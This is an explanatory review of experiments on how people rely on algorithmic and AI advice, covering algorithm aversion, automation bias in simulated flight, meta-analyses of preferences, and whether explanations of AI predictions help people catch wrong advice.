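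In one experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about average earnings and expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time should bid 45 cents.

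| Failures in ten attempts | Value of a turn at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Participants bid less when the tool failed more, as in the earlier experiments. But their bids fell by only 6 cents between the best and the worst tool, while the value of a turn fell by 20 cents. They undervalued the best tool most. This undervaluation is not clear evidence of algorithm aversion, because the demonstrations used someone else's written requests and participants had to write their own. They may have doubted their own skill, or disliked the risk or the effort.

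The kind of failure made little difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). On a questionnaire, however, people expected AI to be significantly less useful after the easy failures than after the hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a strange pattern of errors may not deter people if they can see the pattern. It was easy to see in their experiment because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty.

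### Letting people adjust the model

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a remedy, keeping the bet but letting some people change the model's forecasts. The task in the first study was to predict 20 high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. All 288 participants learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of those who had to accept the forecasts unchanged chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

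The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a study of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. On average, participants adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2.

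People who could adjust the model slightly also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them stayed close to a model that forecast better than they did. They did not need to know which forecasts to change. With a looser limit, the gain in accuracy could disappear. In an airline study, 77% of people who could change half of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount chose to use it, compared with 47% of those who could change none, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

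Small adjustments therefore affect people's willingness to use a model, as the persuasive explanation in the previous section did, and would do harm if the model were worse than its users. The same doubt applies to other remedies. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion, and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people met the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms. Neither helps users recognise a wrong answer. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) tried something closer to that by explaining why an aid might make mistakes.

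### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues instead tested whether people treat advice differently because it comes from an algorithm. They used the average of earlier participants' guesses as the advice, so they could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had combined the guesses. In the photograph experiment described earlier, people gave this advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm.

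They found the same preference in tasks where taste plays a larger part. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of ten pop songs, they gave the advice a weight of 37% if it came from an algorithm and 21% if it came from other people. When 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would seem to a possible date, the figures were 38% and 26%. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. The researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice, by an average of 14 points.

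The preference shrank when the alternative was a person's own judgement. Logg and colleagues took the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues and had 403 people choose whose forecast would determine their bonus, without showing them any results. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% of people chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people were more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant (2.86 and 2.53). The drop seems to come from this greater confidence in themselves rather than from a lower opinion of the model.

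Expertise had a similar effect. In the last experiment, 70 professionals in US national security and 301 members of the public estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

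Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring algorithmic advice made the professionals less accurate, but three events are weak evidence for that. The advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and such sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline, so anyone who ignored the advice on that question probably did better. The professionals also discounted advice from human forecasters, which shows a general resistance to advice.

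### Why the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest

*Algorithm aversion* examines how people respond to a model after seeing it make mistakes. In its control groups, which had seen no results, people either preferred the model or were about evenly divided. Logg and colleagues also showed their participants no results, so they tested only how people respond to algorithms before seeing them perform. They point out that other researchers have cited *Algorithm aversion* as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, which it did not claim.

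When participants had no information about performance, Dietvorst's were split between the model and themselves on the airline task, while 66% of Logg's chose the model on the same task. Differences between the samples may explain this, so neither result is a good estimate of how often people in general prefer an algorithm.

The papers also use different standards, one based on accuracy and the other on a comparison of labels. Another experiment by Logg and colleagues, with 671 people, allows both comparisons. Participants received advice either from one person or from an algorithm that averaged the guesses of 314 people. They gave the algorithm a weight of 34% and the person 24%, which counts as appreciation of the algorithm when the labels are compared. But the average of 314 guesses deserved a weight close to 100%, while a single person's guess deserved about 50%. By the standard of accuracy,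 participants underused the algorithm more than the person, by about 66 percentage points compared with 26.

The relevance of each result depends on how soon people learn whether the advice was right. A shop manager who uses a sales forecast sees its errors every week, so the relevant results are those from people who had received feedback. Forecasts about the climate or a war may take years to check, as Logg and colleagues note, so people must decide whether to trust a model before they have seen it succeed or fail.

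### What pooled experiments say about preferences

Two meta-analyses from 2025 combine experiments that compare reactions to AI with reactions to people. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A positive value means that people preferred AI to humans.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research. The average effect size was −0.21, which indicates an aversion to AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The aversion has weakened over the years and was close to zero in the most recent experiments. It was also smaller in experiments that resembled real life more closely, which suggests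 that artificial scenarios have exaggerated it.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI only when they both think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the decision to take account of them as individuals. Someone might therefore accept a computer's stock forecast but want a human doctor to look for skin cancer, even if the computer is more accurate. Their meta-analysis covered 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. One check split tasks at the median rating of AI's capability and of the need for personal treatment. The average effects were as follows.

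| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The effects kept the same signs when Qin and colleagues removed outliers or kept only the better studies. How much logic or emotion a task involved did not predict when people would prefer AI. Results varied greatly within each cell. Even in the one favourable to AI, the expected range for a new study ran from −0.26 to +0.66, so a single experiment there could easily find aversion.

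The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a body, such as robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to intangible algorithms, according to *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a summary by MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works. The conflict may be due to differences in the studies they pooled, since one covers consumers and the other includes hiring, policing and work schedules.

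A preference for humans is not necessarily algorithm aversion, because people are right to prefer a human if AI is worse at the task. The pooled effects also mix attitudes with behaviour, and MIT Sloan reports that people in the second meta-analysis favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

### Omission and commission errors in simulated flight

In experiments on automation bias, researchers give people an aid that is usually right and then make it fail. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft with or without such an aid. Skitka's NASA report, discussed earlier, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

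Students with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without it, so the aid must have caused most of these omission errors. Commission errors, in which students obeyed a wrong instruction from the aid, have no such comparison group, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid obeyed all six wrong instructions.

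In the published abstract, students without an aid did better on a monitoring task, but in the NASA report, students with the aid scored higher across all 100 events. These results can both be true. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students with it made about 11 more correct responses than students without it. On the 12 events where it failed, they made about 6 fewer. Each failure therefore lowered the score by about four times as much as each success raised it. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about 20% of events, but they would probably start to check it more often.

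The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed it when it was wrong, so their overreliance did not come from an inflated opinion of it. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students put both figures at about 82%. Commission errors were correlated with a sense of shared responsibility (r = 0.66). The more students felt that the aid had taken over the job of monitoring, the more of its wrong instructions they followed, though the correlation cannot show which came first.

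A second experiment in the NASA report tested remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a significant difference to either type of error. Students taught only that they must check the aid did not improve significantly either. Those also taught about the two errors and how to avoid them made fewer commission errors, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but they have to keep watching without a prompt to catch an event the aid misses.

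Pilots made errors similar to the students'. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Researchers have since found automation bias in doctors and other clinicians.

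### Both failures in one experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for algorithm aversion and automation bias in the same people. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

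People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, which understates how readily they deferred to it. The advice was right half the time and each question had two possible answers, so it must have matched people's first answer in about half the rounds. If people changed their answer only when the advice disagreed with it, they did so in about 46% of disagreements.

Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered less than how it was described. People followed the well-tested human most, but among advisers described as still in training, they followed the AI more than the human. Their own skill also mattered. People who had got every practice question wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

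Horowitz and Kahn's main claim is that the rate of switching after AI advice varies with people's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and a better balance among those who know a lot.

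The switching rate alone cannot support that reading, because it counts both good and bad changes of mind. The people Horowitz and Kahn call balanced switched less than those they call averse. When the advice is no better than a coin toss, a low rate of switching is not a mistake.

A further analysis by Horowitz and Kahn is more informative because it separates corrections from cases where people gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Among people who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI, about half of these changes were corrections, as would be expected if they were right half the time at first and switched at random. The share rose to nearly 70% among those with the most background. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at judging its advice, but they may also differ in other ways, since the experimenters did not assign that knowledge at random.

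### Advice designed to be wrong

In most of these experiments, following the advice would have been sensible at least some of the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) instead used questions that its AI system, the language model Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which texts on the internet seldom mention. In five experiments, 3,132 people received six such questions and could decline to answer any of them.

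In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers it had produced earlier, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, where it appeared automatically, they declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

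People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Without money at stake, they were correct on 9.2% of questions in the last three experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Filling gaps in knowledge with bad guesses would not lower the number of right answers, so many people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. People with AI were also more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, they averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

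Financial incentives helped a little. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer. When participants could choose whether to consult the AI, those with the incentive did so less often. In one of these experiments, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the incentive. Their accuracy with AI was 16% rather than 11%, and they declined 8% of questions rather than 2%, still far below the 41% declined by people who had the same incentive but no AI. These figures imply that people with the incentive and AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

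Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI cannot be called sensible delegation because its advice was bad, but the participants did not know it was bad. Under the payment rule, they could expect to gain by answering whenever they were more than 50% sure, and those with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. Given what they believed, they were right to answer. Their mistake was to believe a fluent answer about an obscure detail, and whether that was unreasonable depends on how often such systems are right about similar questions. Several stronger models often answered these questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest one. With such a model, the same willingness to follow AI would have raised scores on most of the questions.

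Even so, Logg's participants moved less than halfway towards nearly perfect advice, while most people in the film experiments seem to have accepted false answers. One likely reason is that Logg's participants had to give their own estimate first. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own had no earlier estimate to defend, and many probably had no idea of the answer. The film experiments are closer to how people use a search engine or a chatbot.

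### What each design can detect

Two hypothetical people receive advice from a model that is right more often than they are. One accepts all of the advice and the other rejects all of it. The experimental designs in this section would lead to very different conclusions about them.

| Design | Accepts everything | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between the model and oneself | Makes the best bet | Shows algorithm aversion |
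| Same advice under two labels | Weight of 100% under both, so no preference | Weight of 0% under both, so no preference |
| Wrong advice only | Makes every possible error | Makes no error because of the advice |

Asking people to choose between forecasters can reveal aversion, because the experimenter knows which choice pays more, but it can't reveal automation bias. Participants who hand all ten forecasts to the model are following the best policy available and have no chance to overrule a bad forecast. Participants who can make small adjustments can overrule the model somewhat, but they can still do well without knowing where it goes wrong.

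Advice-taking experiments measure how far people shift their estimates toward the advice, which can't be seen from a yes-or-no choice. When two groups receive identical advice under different labels, any difference in their average shift must come from what they believe about the source. The experimenter can't tell whether either group shifted far enough without also knowing how good the advice is. If the advice is nearly perfect, as in the photograph task, shifting further toward it is always better, so the experiment cannot show overreliance.

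Experiments in which all the advice is wrong can show how much harm an aid does when it fails, especially if they include an unaided group that faces the same cases. They cannot show underreliance, because there is no correct advice to reject, and a participant who distrusts all computers would look like a careful judge. Skitka's flight simulator experiment avoided this problem by including 88 correct announcements alongside 12 failures, so it could show that the aid was both useful and harmful.

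To distinguish people who judge advice well from people who are simply trusting or suspicious, an experiment must give the same people both right and wrong advice and score their responses to each separately. The advice also needs to be wrong about as often as it would be in real use, because people may learn to treat an aid that is wrong half the time, as in the aircraft task, differently from one that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

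## Experiments that add an explanation to a model's prediction

Researchers usually test the effect of an explanation by giving two groups the same advice about the same cases and explaining it to only one group. If some of the advice is wrong, they can see whether the explanation helped people reject it or only made them more willing to accept all the advice. Results have varied widely. In some experiments, explanations led people to accept more wrong advice, while in one small experiment, nobody who saw the clearest explanation accepted any of the wrong advice.

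### Telling people why an aid might fail

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three experiments with students at Cameron University. The students decided, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, showed a camouflaged soldier.

At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, a reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues named algorithm aversion twelve years later. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation therefore reduced underreliance on good aids but also encouraged overreliance on bad ones.

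The explanation could do both because it described the aid in general, not its output for a particular slide. A student who learns that shadows sometimes cause the aid to make errors might stop seeing an earlier false alarm as proof that the aid is broken, and go back to relying on it. That is sensible only if the aid is usually right, but the student gets the same reassuring explanation even if it is usually wrong. To accept only the good advice, the student would also have to notice whether shadows were likely to cause an error on each slide.

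### Why explanations had seemed to work

By 2021 several research teams had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) re-examined eight of these results and noticed that in each one the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. Four of the eight results used the same measure of accuracy.

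| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (another study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When the AI is this much better, people can improve a lot without judging its advice. On the first task in the table, someone who copied the AI on a random 65% of the reviews and guessed the rest unaided would score 74.4%, almost the same as the people in the study. An explanation that only persuaded people to copy the AI more often would therefore have looked like a success. This fits the finding, described earlier, that heat maps that highlighted random words improved scores on a hotel-review task nearly as much as real ones.

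### An AI no more accurate than its users

Bansal and colleagues wanted participants to do more than copy the AI, so they picked cases on which it was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, was mostly positive or negative. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly. The third task was 20 logic questions of the kind found in the Law School Admission Test. The AI answered 65% of these correctly, and unaided people answered 67% correctly in a pilot study. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus for scores above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI. They learned after each answer whether it was right.

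One group worked without the AI. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and most of them also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What it added to the AI's answer and confidence |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Top answer | Reasons for the AI's answer |
| Top two answers | Reasons for the AI's answer and for its second choice |
| Adaptive | Reasons for the AI's answer, plus reasons for its second choice when its confidence was low |

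For the reviews, the reasons were highlighted words, which the researchers picked using LIME, a widely used method that estimates how much each word influenced a prediction. In another version of the adaptive explanations, one of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases by hand, to test whether better explanations would help more. For the logic questions, the reasons were arguments of one or two sentences, which the researchers adapted from a test preparation book or wrote themselves.

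People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation, did better than both the AI and people working alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. In relative terms, they scored only about 2% higher than people alone on book reviews and 20% higher on the logic questions.

Explanations did not raise these scores. On beer reviews, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. The one-point difference from the score without explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The book reviews and logic questions gave similar results (p = 0.22 and p = 0.64). Neither adaptive explanations nor hand-picked phrases made a significant difference.

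The overall scores combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. The AI was right on 42 of the beer reviews and wrong on only 8, so an equal rise in the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice would have raised people's accuracy. For the effects to cancel out, the acceptance rate for wrong advice had to rise about five times as much as the rate for right advice. One likely reason is that people already accepted most of the right advice without an explanation, which left less room for that rate to rise.

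Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its reasons did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on this task were on reviews that people found easy, so participants could notice them. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to rely on the AI less. In written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the logic questions.

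Explanations may have added little because participants could already see the AI's confidence. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI misjudged only one of the 25 on which it was most confident and seven of the other 25. Someone who copied the AI on the 25 confident cases and judged about 82% of the rest correctly would score 89%, which was the average for beer reviews among people who saw the AI's confidence. This is only an illustration, since reviews that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too. Some participants did describe a similar strategy. Of the 90 who mentioned using the AI's confidence, about a quarter tended to distrust the AI when its confidence was below a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%.

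The AI in these experiments was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Language models have since become much better at logic questions, so a person would now have less to contribute. Researchers who wanted an AI about as accurate as people would need to use harder questions.

### Adaptive explanations

Bansal and colleagues designed adaptive explanations after a pilot study of beer reviews. In the pilot, highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer helped people slightly when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Highlighting words for both answers misled them less. With one-sided highlighting, a reader of one negative book review might see only the most positive sentence highlighted, stop there and miss the unfavourable ending. Adaptive explanations were meant to combine the advantages of both methods by explaining one answer when the AI was confident and two when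 it was not.

When the AI was unsure, seeing the case for both answers made people agree with it less often, as intended. Yet their accuracy did not improve significantly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people struggled to spot the mistakes the AI made with high confidence. That cannot have affected accuracy much on the reviews, because each set contained only one such mistake, and catching it would have added at most two percentage points.

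A bigger obstacle was that the AI was usually right even when its confidence was below the threshold, with 18 right suggestions and 7 wrong ones. If people became more doubtful about all 25, they would reject between two and three right suggestions for every wrong one. A warning of this kind helps only if it also makes people read the review closely enough to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

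### Formulas that people can see

Highlighted words only partly show how a large model works, but a simple formula can be shown in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on whether showing the formula helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The formula behind the prediction used either two of the apartment's features or all eight, and only some participants could see it.

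In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then saw twelve more. For each one, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

People who could see the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, so they had understood it. They were also slightly more confident in it than people with a hidden eight-feature formula were in theirs, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow it any more closely (p = 0.5), although copying it would have made their estimates more accurate. According to figures that Bansal and colleagues took from this research, people's estimates were wrong by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, while the model's own predictions were wrong by $200,000.

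The last two apartments were unusual. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its predictions were far too high. People who saw the formula could in principle have worked this out, but their estimates for the invented apartment stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who did not see it (p = 0.003). For the real two-bathroom apartment, people with no model made the most accurate estimates, and people who could see the formula did worse than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave nearly the same results.

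Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment had an odd layout, and among them the difference between visible and hidden formulas essentially disappeared. This result does not fit well with the idea that a visible formula simply looks more competent, since a note about the layout would not make the formula less impressive. However, the evidence about large errors comes from only two apartments, and one of them had no true price to compare estimates with.

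In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) later tested several forms of explanation on two other tasks, a game called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. Here too, explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. But people finished faster, and their decisions were often more accurate. If the system is usually right, accepting more of its advice, good and bad, can increase both overreliance errors and overall accuracy. The time saved is harder to interpret, because people may finish sooner either because checking is easier or because they check less.

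### Mazes in which errors are easy to see

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes, in which they could vary the effort. Participants had to decide which of four exits was the real one. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a line across the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

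In the first experiment, some of the 340 participants solved easy and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), and others solved hard ones (50 by 50). Without the line, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The line made no clear difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. In the hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The gain in accuracy came from an unplanned analysis, but it suggests that people were not simply rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong.

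In a second experiment, some people received the same route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a line. They had to trace each step through the maze to find out whether it crossed a wall. In medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who received no explanation.

Another experiment with 114 people used only hard mazes and varied the pay. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, so their overreliance was at least partly a response to incentives. The drawn line again reduced overreliance.

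The most striking result came from a version in which the line turned blue after it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but each met only three, which makes 45 decisions. The blue line is also somewhat artificial, because software that can detect an illegal step could reject the AI's route before anyone saw it.

The same reservation applies, less strongly, to the ordinary line. Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. The highlighted praise in the film review described earlier was genuine, so it gave readers no such warning. The maze results show that people will use an explanation to catch errors when it makes those errors easy to spot, but not how many practical tasks allow such explanations.

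### Explaining how an aid works and where it fails

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that people also performed better with an explainable AI on tasks other than mazes. They argue that people struggle to validate a prediction when they cannot see how an algorithm reached it.

In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) had people control a changing system with AI support. Explaining the AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of the people and the AI. When Dzindolet and colleagues studied a similar question in 2003, students also learned why an aid might fail, but some of them ended up trusting a bad aid.

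The difference may depend on whether people can recognise the conditions in which the AI fails. The radiologist in the earlier invented example could use the knowledge that the AI did badly on blurred scans, because blur is easy to see. A radiologist who knew only that the AI had learned from too few scans would find its errors easier to forgive, but would be no better at spotting them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, similarly expect guidance about a task's features to be most useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases.

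In an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a task with the help of automated advice. They used the advice more accurately when they had information about the reasoning behind it, but a figure for the system's confidence did not help. Operators can use such a figure to judge how likely an error is, but not to work out what to check. This result is nearly the reverse of what Bansal and colleagues found, and it suggests that confidence figures are not a general substitute for explanations.

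Some evidence in favour of transparency could also be explained by persuasion. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an imperfect aid. People complied with the aid more and performed better if they had learned beforehand which features of the situation it used. If its advice was usually right, this information could have produced both results just by persuading people to follow the aid.

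### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can also keep the explanation the same but change how they present it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, interventions that push people to think a problem through instead of taking the easiest answer. One example is making people wait before they see the AI's explanation.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, cognitive forcing reduced people's acceptance of both wrong and right advice. When an AI is usually right, people can easily lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

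That dislike matters because forcing works differently from the line across the maze. The line makes checking easier, so people have a reason to check. A forced delay makes accepting the advice slower in every case, including the majority in which the AI was right. Participants in an experiment have to put up with the delay, but people at work may look for a way around it or stop using the system.

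The third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offers some support for having people form a judgement first. Participants estimated all the prices before they knew they would have a model's help. Those who then saw the formula were better at correcting its large errors than people in the first two experiments had been. They may have been more likely to remember that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was odd because they had already looked at it. The comparison is loose, though, because it is between separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

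Bansal and colleagues took a milder approach with their logic questions, placing the AI's answer in a separate panel so that participants could try the question first. On these questions, more participants described using the AI to check an answer they had already reached. On the reviews, where the highlights appeared over the text, more started from the AI's suggestion. Bansal and colleagues warn that delaying advice may stop it from saving people time. More than a quarter of the participants who mentioned using the highlights in reviews had used them to read faster.

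### Explanations that people ignore or resist

An explanation can also have no effect on decisions, or make people less willing to accept good advice. In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the eight-feature formula strayed further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments than other participants did, and their estimates were less accurate. They also found the model's predictions harder to guess. On the odd three-bathroom apartment, however, seeing a formula made people follow the model too closely, so showing more of the model's workings contributed to both underreliance and overreliance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute both problems to information overload, although they looked for the longer formula's effect on ordinary apartments only after seeing their results.

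In the maze experiment, people who received written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who received no explanation. This is evidence against the theory that the mere presence of an explanation makes a system seem competent, because people given directions should then have accepted more wrong suggestions. A long string of directions may impress people less than a fluent argument does.

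*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested how the design of a system affects decisions. Users found detailed reasoning helpful but continued to rely on the AI about as much as before. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them follow its right suggestions and resist its wrong ones. Information about the AI's past performance seemed to make them follow it more, even when it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also asked participants who judged beer reviews whether the AI's assistance was useful. Among those who saw hand-picked adaptive explanations, 70% rated it as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The researchers also analysed 409 written comments about how participants had used the AI. Participants mentioned using the explanations in 138 comments, but they described using them to check the AI's reasoning, the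 main reason for providing explanations, in only 17.

### Why similar experiments reach different results

The AI was about as accurate as its users in both the review and the maze experiments, so its relative accuracy cannot be why explanations reduced overreliance in only one of them. The experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Reviews in Bansal and colleagues | Hard mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues |
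|---|---|---|
| What the comparison group saw | The AI's answer and confidence | The AI's answer |
| Effort of checking without an explanation | Low: a review took about 17 seconds | High: a maze had 2,500 squares |
| Sign of an error in the explanation | Often none | Always a line through a wall |
| Feedback during the main task | After every answer | None |

The comparison groups account for some of the difference. Explanations were compared with a useful confidence figure in the review experiment, but only with a bare answer in the maze experiment. The line might have added less if people in the mazes had also known how confident the AI was. But someone who doubts the AI still has to read a highlighted review to check its answer, while in a maze they only have to follow the line. The effort saved and the visible errors seem more important than the comparison groups, though the mazes had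 both advantages and the experiments cannot fully separate them. The written directions come closest to separating them, because they contained the same errors as the line but saved little effort, and they did not help.

In these experiments, explanations helped only the people who got less feedback, though one might expect feedback to make explanations more useful. They helped people in the mazes, who had feedback only during training, but not people judging reviews, who were told the right answer every time.

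Feedback does seem to help across a larger group of studies. Berger and colleagues re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI, only ten of which gave participants feedback on the right answer. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone, although that estimate was uncertain. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues also found that participants learned to follow a more accurate AI over time if they had informative signals.

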